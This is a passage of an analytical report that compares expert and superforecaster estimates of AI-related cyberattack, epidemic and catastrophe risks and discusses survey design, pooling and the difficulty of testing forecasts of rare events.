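| Hobbyists | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Individual professionals | under 0.01% | 0% | 0.03% |
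| Teams of about ten, such as criminal groups | 0.08% | 0.03% | 11% |
| States such as North Korea and Iran | 1.3% | 8.5% | 12% |
| Leading states such as the US, China and Russia | 2.9% | 32% | 4.7% |
| At least one attack | 4% | 38% | 26% |

The experts and the superforecasters arrive at fairly similar totals, but most of the experts' total comes from the leading states, while most of the superforecasters' comes from criminal groups and states such as North Korea. For the leading states, the two groups differ mainly on willingness. The median expert gave a 35% chance that at least one of these states would be willing to release such a worm in a given year, while the median superforecaster gave 5%. For teams of about ten people, they differ mainly on capability. The experts gave such a team a 1% chance of developing an elite exploit and a 5% chance of managing the rest of the work, while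 the superforecasters gave 25% and 50%. The authors put the willingness of these teams at 4%, the experts at 60% and the superforecasters at 90%.

The experts' figure for leading states looks too high. Halstead and Righetti point out that such states have probably been able to release damaging worms since 1998, and that only Russia has done so, with NotPetya. One attack in 26 years suggests a yearly chance of about 4%. Only four experts answered this part of the survey, so the median is the average of the middle two answers.

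The formula treats the classes as independent, since it multiplies their chances of not attacking. But they weren't independent in 2017, when a single leak gave the same tools to Russia and to North Korea, the apparent source of WannaCry. The two worms appeared within about two months of each other. If some common cause always made the classes attack in the same years, the experts' chance of at least one attack would fall from 38% to 32%, the figure for the leading states alone. The superforecasters' chance would fall further, from 26% to 12%, because two classes contribute almost equally to their total. Dependence would also raise the total damage in a bad year, an effect this model leaves out.

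Dependence also affects the historical rate. Halstead and Righetti count two major attacks between 2009 and 2025 and derive a rate of about 13% a year. If we count the leak as one event that led to two attacks, the rate of such events is about 6% a year.

A more serious problem is that the model treats everyone in a class as equally capable. Suppose AI lets 25% of individual professionals develop the exploit, and 8% of those can do the rest of the work, the authors' estimate for that class today. Then 2% of the class can release a worm. The authors put the chance that at least one professional is willing at 85%, so the model gives a chance of 0.02 × 0.85, or 1.7% a year.

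But the class has between 10,000 and 100,000 members, so 2% of it is hundreds or thousands of capable people, and only one of them has to be willing. If willingness is unrelated to skill and each person decides separately, the chance is

$$1-(1-0.85)^{0.02}\approx 3.7\%$$

The same correction raises the result from 1.7% to 7.7% with the superforecasters' figures of 7% for the rest of the work and 99% for willingness. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that including the number of attackers as a separate quantity might have been better.

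### Modelled and direct results

In the full simulation, the assumed AI capability raised the expected damage from the first major worm by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The top of each 90% interval was between ten and a hundred times the bottom. The medians for the authors, experts and superforecasters were usually within a factor of ten of each other.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the three sets of results share several inputs. Respondents didn't estimate the damage from an attack, so the simulation used the authors' range of $1 billion to $150 billion for everyone's results. If that range is ten times too high, all three sets of results will be about ten times too high. The authors also moved their own estimates towards the survey's where they thought the evidence on attackers' capabilities was ambiguous, and all the respondents had read the same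 background paper by the authors.

The first wave of the survey also asked about the total risk directly. The median answers were:

| Question about 2026 | Experts, no further AI progress | Experts, with the assumed capability | Superforecasters, no further AI progress | Superforecasters, with the assumed capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage | about 12% | 41% | about 5% | 15% |
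| Expected damage from all such worms | $15 billion | $67 billion | $10 billion | $33 billion |

Both groups' estimates of the chance of a $10 billion attack roughly tripled, although the experts' estimates were more than twice as high as the superforecasters'.

Halstead and Righetti consider the estimates of $10 billion and $15 billion without further AI progress implausible, because past worms have caused only about $1 billion of damage a year on average. Very small probabilities may explain much of the gap between the estimates and past damage. The estimates are expected values, calculated from the chances respondents gave to several ranges of total damage. The median expert gave a 0.095% chance to damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. Using the midpoint of that range, this adds about $5 billion to the experts' estimate, a third of the total. The superforecasters' 0.1% adds about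 $5.5 billion, more than half of theirs. Few people can tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% chance, and choosing one over the other changes the estimate by billions of dollars.

The relative increase is less sensitive to such errors. If somebody's estimates are ten times too high both with and without the AI capability, the ratio between them is still correct. But the background paper may have influenced the ratio. Respondents had read its argument that elite exploits are the main obstacle to such worms before estimating how much the risk would rise if that obstacle disappeared. Their answers show that they found the argument convincing, but aren't independent evidence that it is true.

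Respondents also compared ways of releasing a model with this capability, including keeping it behind a company's own service with safeguards and giving selected defenders unrestricted access four months before everyone else. The median expert and the median superforecaster thought each of these two options would reduce the risk compared with immediate open release, but individuals disagreed widely about how much. Some doubted that four months would be long enough to fix the flaws that defenders found.

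### A forecast that may have been too late

Respondents also estimated when AI would reach the assumed capability. According to the report's summary, the median estimate was 2031 among experts and 2029 among superforecasters. A later chapter gives 2032 and 2030 for the same question, and the report doesn't explain the difference.

Halstead and Righetti now think both pairs of dates look conservative. When the respondents answered, AI models were good at finding flaws in software but poor at turning them into working attacks. Anthropic later tested whether its models could exploit a set of known flaws in a web browser. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Claude Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

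This doesn't prove the forecasts wrong. Anthropic's own experts ran the tests with large computing budgets, so the results are weak evidence of what a moderately skilled hacker could do in three months. None of the exploits Anthropic described met every part of the report's definition. Anthropic also gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, whereas the survey's scenario assumed open release. Halstead and Righetti say only that they find it difficult to rule out that a freely available version without safeguards would reach the threshold.

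If the dates turn out to be too late, both groups probably made the same error. They had seen the same weak results from the same generation of models, so adding more respondents would not have helped. The risk estimates don't depend on the dates, because respondents were assuming that the capability existed. If it arrives early, the higher figures would apply sooner than the panel expected.

GovAI's threshold is closer to real harm than a benchmark score because it describes what people can do with a model, so it avoids much of the dispute that divided SaferAI's two groups. But to check whether a new model has crossed it, somebody would have to recruit moderately skilled hackers and watch them work for three months, by which time the model might be out of date. A Cybench score takes far less time to obtain, but experts disagree about what it means.

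### What each design protected and lost

GovAI's respondents didn't see each other's answers, so they couldn't copy one another's mistakes, but they also couldn't explain their reasoning. The experts may have put the leading states' willingness at 35% because they had a war in mind, or because they read the question differently from the superforecasters. A short conversation might have shown why, and the answer would have changed the model's result a great deal.

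Halstead and Righetti now think they should have shown respondents the full report, including its estimates. That would make disagreements easier to understand but agreement less informative. They could avoid this drawback by collecting a first set of answers before revealing the estimates.

Participants in SaferAI's pilot identified their main disagreement and several ambiguities in the question within two hours of discussion, and later conversations showed that two people had misunderstood the question. However, the pilot produced effectively only two independent judgements. The December study had nine experts, but if all nine took part in the same discussion, that discussion could have moved all their answers in the same direction.

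A future study could collect private answers to every question before any discussion, then randomly assign people to several small groups. The first answers would show how much the groups differed by chance, and the later changes would show the effect of discussion. The study would need many more people than the pilot had. If groups varied as much as they did on the pilot's hardest challenge, six groups of three would still leave a standard error of about 10 points. At GovAI's rate of pay, those 18 people would cost about $12,600. Recruitment may be a bigger obstacle than pay, since SaferAI sent twenty invitations and received five usable sets of answers.

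## What expert panels estimate about AI-related catastrophes

The panels on cyberattacks were small, with at most nine security experts in SaferAI's studies and eight in GovAI's. Four larger panels have estimated the chance of AI-related catastrophes more broadly. Their main estimates range from 0.3% to 70%, largely because the panels answered different questions.

### Epidemics and a virology test

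In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3%, or about one such epidemic every 330 years.

The specialists came from leading molecular biology laboratories, a research consortium, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. About 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest reported expertise in one.

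They then estimated the risk again under thirteen scenarios about what language models could do in early 2026. In one scenario, a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures skill at fixing experiments that have gone wrong. The median specialist put the yearly risk in that case at 1.5%, five times the baseline. The superforecasters' results were similar.

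In another scenario, AI enabled half of non-experts to make living influenza virus, and the median estimate was 1.25%. Adding two safeguards to the scenario lowered the median to 0.4%, removing about nine-tenths of the increase. AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards), and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Some of the reduction may have little to do with AI, because screening would also stop attackers who didn't use it.

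The test result produced the higher of the two estimates, which is odd because a model that does well on a written test seems less dangerous than one that lets half of non-experts make a virus. The specialists may have thought a high-scoring model would also help trained scientists, or the difference may be noise in the medians of a small panel.

Most participants expected no model to match the virologists until after 2030. But the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The Institute thinks models have probably also met another of the conditions, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats.

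The panel's estimate is not necessarily 1.5% now. A specialist who expects a result after 2030 but has to imagine it in early 2026 must imagine AI advancing much faster than she expected. She may raise her estimate partly because she assumes other abilities would come with that result. If the model passes the test without those abilities, her estimate should be lower.

A later survey suggests that this matters. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a panel of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The panel answered in or after August 2025, when o3 had already matched the virologists, and its median estimate of the risk for 2028 was again 0.3%. The question was slightly broader, since it also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage. The two panels had different members, so the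 comparison is loose, but the later panel evidently didn't think the risk had reached 1.5%.

### What novices did in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial of whether AI models help beginners with laboratory work. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a set of tasks. The three main tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus, which together represent the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet.

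Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three tasks. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial found no significant uplift.

This result contradicts the forecasts. The median forecast from Parry and colleagues' panel was that 12% would succeed without models and 27% with them. If the true rate with models had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. The superforecasters came closest, with a median forecast of 16% for the group with models, and the virologists were furthest off at 40%.

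The trial can't rule out a smaller benefit, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues found that more people with models than without reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked. After the trial, they combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

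The trial therefore neither confirms nor refutes the panel's estimate of epidemic risk. It tested only novices, so it provides little evidence about what a trained biologist could do with the same models. It didn't test obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory or combining the steps into one project. It used models from mid-2025, and later ones may help more. Even a large uplift wouldn't have confirmed the 1.5%, because an epidemic also requires a virus that spreads and either an accident or somebody who wants to cause one.

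The trial weakens the argument that a model which does well on the virology test makes novices more dangerous. The participants could use o3, the model that had matched the virologists, but models often gave them incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer or ask a useful follow-up question. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

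After seeing the results and each other's forecasts, 65 of the 77 forecasters estimated the epidemic risk again. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, nine raised them and 30 didn't change them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

This is a small change for people who had overestimated the models' usefulness so badly, but it makes sense if most of the risk doesn't come from novices. Parry and colleagues also asked what the risk would be if a repeat of the trial with newer models gave various results. The median was 0.3% if 5% of the novices with models succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did. These answers lie close to a straight line:

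$$\text{yearly risk}\approx 0.2\%+0.02\,s$$

where *s* is the novices' success rate. On this rough reading, about two-thirds of the 0.3% would remain even if no novice could do the work.

### A harmful event by 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the wave of 19 May to 10 June 2026. Respondents estimated the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. The Institute's summary does not report the spread of answers.

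To compare these figures with a yearly risk, we can assume that the chance of an event is the same every year. If *P* is the chance over *T* years, the yearly rate is

$$r=1-(1-P)^{1/T}$$

From mid-2026 to the end of 2050 is about 24.5 years, so 62% corresponds to 3.9% a year and 70% to 4.8%.

A constant rate is a strong assumption for a technology that changes this fast, but we can check it against the dates respondents gave. Both groups thought that if such an event happened, it had a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031 and an even chance by 2035. A constant rate of 3.9% would reach those points in late 2030 and late 2035, which fits their answers well. The respondents may have expected better protection to offset more capable AI, or they may simply have spread the risk evenly over the period.

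Most of these events would be far smaller than the epidemic in the biological study. Respondents most often expected the events to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Transport accidents were among the less common answers, but one bad crash could meet the threshold.

The survey also covered a much larger disaster, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The experts' medians depended on how fast AI advances by 2030:

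| Chance of the disaster by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the increase from slow to rapid progress as roughly fivefold. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase is more than twelvefold by 2030.

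### Twenty-four risks in five years

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study by researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. In three rounds between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to weapons, over the five years to late 2030. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

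For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, so 10 points on catastrophic meant a 10% chance of that outcome. The catastrophic level included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of financial loss, or intangible harms such as a total surveillance state. The researchers then took the mean of the experts' answers.

If organisations and governments took no further measures against AI risks, the experts' mean estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest estimates were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for cyberattacks and weapons. With "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", both estimates fell to 12%, but those for all 24 risks stayed above 5%. Saeri and colleagues deliberately didn't specify these efforts further, so different experts may have imagined quite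 different policies.

The mean conceals a wide spread. For dangerous capabilities, the 95% interval around the mean runs from 16.9% to 26.4%, and 120 experts had declared expertise in that risk. If they all rated it, we can estimate the standard deviation of their answers:

$$\frac{26.4-16.9}{2\times 1.96}\times\sqrt{120}\approx 26.5\text{ points}$$

The standard deviation is larger than the mean of 21.5%, although no answer can be below zero. A panel in which 60% of the experts said zero and 40% said 54% would have almost the same mean and standard deviation. The real answers were surely more varied, but many must have been far below 21.5%, and the median probably was too.

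The interval is also too narrow if the experts' errors are correlated. Seeing charts of everyone's answers and reading each other's comments between rounds could have had this effect. If the correlation were only 0.1, the 120 experts would provide about as much information as nine independent ones.

### Different questions

The table gives the main estimates as constant yearly rates. For the five-year and 24.5-year questions, the conversion assumes that the risk stays the same throughout the period.

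| Outcome | Period | Pooled by | Estimate | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-caused epidemic that kills over 100,000 | 2028 | Median | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| The same, if a model matches top virologists | 2028 | Median | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | Mid-2026 to 2050 | Median | 62% | 3.9% |
| AI kills over 10% of humanity, after rapid progress | Mid-2026 to 2050 | Median | 5% | 0.2% |
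| Catastrophe from AI's dangerous capabilities | Late 2025 to late 2030 | Mean | 21.5% | 4.7% |
| The same, with pragmatic measures | Late 2025 to late 2030 | Mean | 12% | 2.5% |

These rates still can't be ranked against each other because they measure different risks. The epidemic question includes epidemics unrelated to AI, while the others count only harm from AI. The outcomes also range from 50 deaths to more than 800 million.

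The thresholds for deaths and money don't match either. If a government values a life at $10 million, fifty deaths are equivalent to $500 million, so the 2026 survey's death threshold is 200 times lower than its $100 billion threshold. A million deaths are equivalent to $10 trillion, so in the Delphi study the money threshold is 100 times lower than the death threshold. People who picture a mass killing when they read "catastrophic" may therefore misunderstand the Delphi result. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* described it as a one-in-five chance of dangerous capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions", but an expert could also have given points for financial losses or the loss of democracy without expecting any deaths.

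The question in the 2026 survey was about harm from a single event, whereas some of the Delphi experts added up harm over five years. One expert doubted that anybody could keep the cost of AI misinformation below $100 billion over that period, however much they spent. Losses added up this way can count as catastrophic even if no single one is unusually large. For example, the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and five years at that rate would exceed $100 billion, though only part of those losses involves AI.

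The answer scale may have raised the Delphi figures further. An expert with no idea how bad a risk is might divide the 100 points evenly among the five levels, which puts 20% on catastrophe, while an expert who thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in ten thousand has to enter 0.01 points. Experts could enter fractions, and at least one gave 0.1 points to some levels, but a form with 100 points encourages whole-number answers.

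The way experts were recruited probably affected the estimates too. Some of the Delphi experts nominated themselves, and only 20% of the 826 people the researchers invited directly or through colleagues completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey, and who rate only their own specialities, may be unusually worried. Some specialists in the biological study were recruited at workshops on AI and biosecurity, which could have a similar effect. That study also included a separate group of superforecasters, whose answers provide some check on the specialists' answers. Superforecasters generally gave lower estimates than specialists for biological catastrophes in a 2022 tournament, according to Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, but not for the 50-death event in the 2026 survey.

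### Whether the answers fit together

Some of the answers in the 2026 survey are consistent with each other. An AI disaster that kills a tenth of humanity can't be more likely than one that kills at least 50 people, because it also kills at least 50 people. The experts gave the larger disaster at most a 5% chance by 2050, compared with 62% for the smaller one. Their estimates for AI and for all causes are also compatible. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI disaster killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 15% chance of a disaster of that size from any cause.

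The Delphi figures are harder to reconcile with the survey's. Multiplying the survey's 62% by the one-in-four chance of an early event gives about 16% by 2031. The Delphi experts put the chance of catastrophe from one of their 24 risks alone at 21.5% over roughly the same period. A single event that killed a million people or cost more than $100 billion would also count in the survey, where the threshold for deaths is far lower. If both panels had held the same beliefs about such events, the survey's figure should have been higher. Intangible harms, losses added up over several years, the use of means and the choice of experts could all contribute to the gap, but nobody can tell from the published answers how much each one does.

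The 24 Delphi figures also imply a lot of catastrophes when we add them up. With 18 risks at 10% or more and the other six above 5%, the expected number of risks that end in catastrophe within five years is at least

$$18\times 0.10+6\times 0.05=2.1$$

This holds whether or not the risks are independent, but the chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how they are related. If they were independent, it would be at least 89%. If they overlapped as much as possible, it could be as low as 21.5%, the highest figure for any single risk, but each catastrophe would then have to count under about ten headings on average. The risks certainly overlap somewhat, since an AI-designed biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Saeri and colleagues warn that they didn't ask for the joint probability and that the outcomes are probably correlated.

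Different people rated different risks, so no single expert has to believe all of this. But if the 24 figures are real probabilities, either at least one catastrophe is very likely by late 2030 or catastrophes would come in large clusters. It seems more reasonable to use the figures as a rough guide to which risks worry specialists most. Even then, the order at the top is uncertain, because the three risks with the highest average severity all scored 3.49 out of 5.

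The forecasts about the laboratory trial seem inconsistent. Before the results, the median forecast was that 27% of novices with models would succeed, and the median estimate of epidemic risk was 0.3%. But when forecasters imagined a repeat in which 25% succeeded, the median risk estimate was 0.7%. If they already expected about that many successes, their original estimate should arguably have been closer to 0.7%. Each forecaster may still have been consistent, because the person with the median answer to one question need not have the median answer to the other. People may also have treated the imagined result as new information simply because the question drew attention to it.

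### What a median hides

The forecasters in Parry and colleagues' first survey disagreed widely about the yearly risk of an outbreak. Their median estimate was 0.3%, but a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% (one in 20,000 years) or less, and another quarter put it at 1% (one in a century) or more. The upper quartile is 200 times the lower. If each outbreak killed 100,000 people, the expected number of deaths per year would be 5 at the lower quartile, 300 at the median and 1,000 at the upper quartile.

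A government might do nothing about the lowest of these risks and spend heavily on the highest. The median doesn't show that disagreement. Even with the quartiles, the mean could be anywhere from about 0.33%, if everyone gave the lowest answer possible for their quarter of the panel, to about 25%, if everyone in the top quarter was certain that the outbreak would happen. The upper limit is unrealistic, but a few answers of 10% or 20% would raise the mean well above 0.3%.

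A small change in the median can also hide larger changes in people's answers. The median fell by only 0.1 percentage points after the trial, but the interquartile range narrowed a lot for the risk estimates under imagined future trial results. The forecasters learned the trial's outcome and saw each other's predictions at the same time, so they may have moved closer together partly because of the evidence and partly because they imitated each other.

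Comparing medians between scenarios causes a related problem. The increase from 0.3% to 1.5% in the biological study doesn't mean the typical specialist thought the risk would rise fivefold. Suppose three specialists start at 0.1%, 0.3% and 1.5%. If the first moves to 2% and the others don't change their answers, the median rises from 0.3% to 1.5%, even though two of the three expect no increase. To avoid this, an analyst can calculate each person's change first, then take the median of those changes. The Forecasting Research Institute did something similar in its 2026 survey when it calculated each expert's ratio of AI risk to total risk. The median expert attributed 67% of the risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

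## Testing calibration when the catastrophe has not happened

Suppose one panel puts the yearly risk of a catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%. By the rule of three, an observer needs about 300 quiet years to reject the higher estimate at the usual 5% level. That is still too short for a fair test, because even if the risk is 0.1%, there is a 26% chance of at least one catastrophe in that time. To keep the chance of backing the wrong panel at 5% or less, whichever panel is right, the observer needs about 630 years and should back the first panel if three or more catastrophes happen. After only ten quiet years, an observer who began undecided between the panels should still give the first one a 48% chance of being right.

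An analyst can collect these years faster by asking about many different events. Watching 63 kinds of disaster for ten years also gives 630 forecast-years, but the disasters would have to be unrelated. Even then, a good score would only show that the panel is calibrated on average over the 63 kinds. The analyst would still have to assume, as with seed questions, that the skill carries over to the disaster she cares about.

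Researchers have no record of AI catastrophes to test forecasts against, so they use substitutes. They check the same forecasters' short-run predictions, score forecasters on how well they predict each other's answers, or ask one question in several ways to see whether the answer stays the same.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warned that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-run proxies are hard to find. Later that year, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament designed with these problems in mind. Its *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part over four months.

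In 80,000 Hours' interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the Institute's research director describes the design. His team spent about six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to extinction. In the first stage, participants made forecasts alone. In the second, superforecasters teamed up with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and they revised their answers. In the third, the organisers combined these groups into mixed teams. In the fourth, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants explained their reasoning at every stage, and wrote about five million words.

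Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, gives these median forecasts:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

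The experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. If the evidence available in 2022 supported a single figure, at least one group missed it by a factor of 2.8 or more, since 2.8 × 2.8 is about 8. We can therefore tell before 2100 that at least one group's estimate was far off, but not which group's.

The experts were no more worried than the other group about extinction from natural causes such as an asteroid impact, which both groups put at about 0.004%. Karger takes this as a sign that experts don't inflate small probabilities in general, since here they had historical data to work from. This is a fair point, but both groups may have relied on the same published estimates, which would make their agreement weaker evidence.

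### Four months of argument

The organisers offered money for persuasive arguments, but few people changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side materially moved the other. They would find this puzzling if participants had weighed evidence methodically, but less so if people mostly look for support for what they already think, especially when no outcome will soon show whether they were right.

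Some participants gave more mundane reasons in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and by then they had forgotten the details. Another doubted that comment threads suited such complex arguments and had wanted to set up calls. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

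The make-up of the expert group could also explain part of the gap. A commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the less worried experts left more often, the median of those who stayed would overstate expert concern. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

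Disagreement about timing also explains some of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that AI able to replace human labour cheaply exists by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%, so the ratio between them fell from about nine to six. (The second question counted extinction from any cause, so the comparison is slightly inexact.) Karger also describes a later project in which people concerned about AI gave a 40% chance to a cluster of very bad outcomes from AI within the next 1,000 years, and sceptics gave 30%. The two groups agree far more about the risk over that period than about the risk this century.

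### Thirty-eight resolved questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. The best and worst participant groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or about the 3rd percentile.

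The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, which is like moving from the 50th percentile to the 84th. This improvement was more than five times the largest gap between the groups, so among capable people, pooling forecasts mattered far more than which group the forecasters belonged to.

Even the pooled median showed only weak signs of beating a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, and no sign of beating one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither rule. Metaculus reports a better record for its own pooled forecasts on AI, which it says robustly beat naive baselines, though it assessed those forecasts itself.

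These results are a weak test of forecasts for rare events. The simple rules did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen, and any low forecast gets those right. Even if all 38 questions had concerned unrelated events with a 1% chance each, there would have been a 68% chance that none of them happened. With a 0.1% chance each, that figure rises to 96%. It would therefore have been hard to tell from the outcomes whether a panel had confused a 1% chance with a 0.1% chance.

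The resolved questions give little help in judging the long-run estimates, because the accurate forecasters did not tend to agree about the long run. The Institute found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and estimates of each long-run risk, none of them statistically significant.

This may mean that skill at short-run questions has nothing to do with judging extinction risk, but it may also mean that 38 questions are too few to identify the skilled people. Participants had to answer only a random selection of the short-run questions, which adds more noise. Suppose lasting skill accounts for 30% of the variation in people's scores and luck for the rest. A true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would then show up as about

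$$0.3\times\sqrt{0.3}\approx 0.16$$

With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so a real link of that size could easily have gone undetected in the tournament. Either way, nobody can use the short-run scores to decide between the estimates of 0.38% and 3%.

### Choosing short-run questions that matter

An organiser can look for questions whose answers would change people's estimates of long-run risk. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, asked experts to build simple networks of such questions for AI risk. For each early event, an expert estimates how likely it is and how much the long-run risk would change if it happened.

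Karger gives an example that shows the limits of this. For one possible event before 2030, the sceptics said that their estimate of AI risk would rise from 0.1% to about 1% if it happened. But they gave it only about a 1% chance. For their answers to be consistent, their estimate if it doesn't happen has to be *x*, where

$$0.1\%=0.01\times 1\%+0.99\,x\quad\Rightarrow\quad x\approx 0.09\%$$

Their own forecasts therefore imply a 99% chance that the answer will lower their estimate only from 0.1% to 0.09%. Although the question is highly relevant, it will probably settle nothing. The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030 and may be a little more informative. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

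### How panels have forecast AI progress

The clearest pattern in the resolved questions is that both groups underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group assigned in 2022 to the later results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
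| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four outcomes weren't independent, because faster progress in language models would raise all four results together, so it is safer to count the forecasts as one large mistake than as four. If the outcomes had been independent, their joint probability would have been one in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and one in 500 by the experts'. If they always occurred together, it would have been 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts.

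The forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated progress in climate technology. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50, and their median forecasts for the amount of carbon dioxide captured directly from the air were 32 and 60 times too high. No single correction for optimism or pessimism would have fixed both sets of errors.

Later panels have made the same mistake about AI. The Institute's biosecurity panel made it with the virology test, and GovAI's respondents probably made it with AI-built exploits. ForecastBench, which compares AI systems' forecasts with a superforecaster baseline from 2024, may be another case. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, superforecasters on an Institute panel had expected AI to pass that baseline in 2028, experts in 2030 and the public in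 2033. Dominus's *The copier line* (2026) recounts that the Institute was reporting by July 2026 that AI had matched the baseline, but disputes the claim. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) had rejected similar claims in the spring, though the company sells superforecasters' services. If the Institute is right, even the superforecasters' date was about two years too late.

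People remember misses better than unremarkable hits, so a list like this exaggerates the problem. The four tournament questions are the best evidence on the list, because the organisers chose them before anyone knew the answers.

The panels' underestimates of what models can do don't show that their risk estimates are also too low. Catastrophic risk also depends on what people manage to do with the models, and before the laboratory trial a similar panel greatly overestimated how well novices with models would do. These two errors push a risk estimate in opposite directions. Correcting only the error about what models can do would not bring the groups' estimates together either, since superforecasters who took advanced AI by 2070 for granted still gave extinction only a 1% chance.

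### Reciprocal scoring

When the outcome won't be known in time, an organiser can score forecasters by comparing their forecasts with other people's. In *reciprocal scoring*, which Karger, Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock proposed in 2021, two groups forecast the same thing without communicating, and each person earns more the closer her forecast is to the other group's median.

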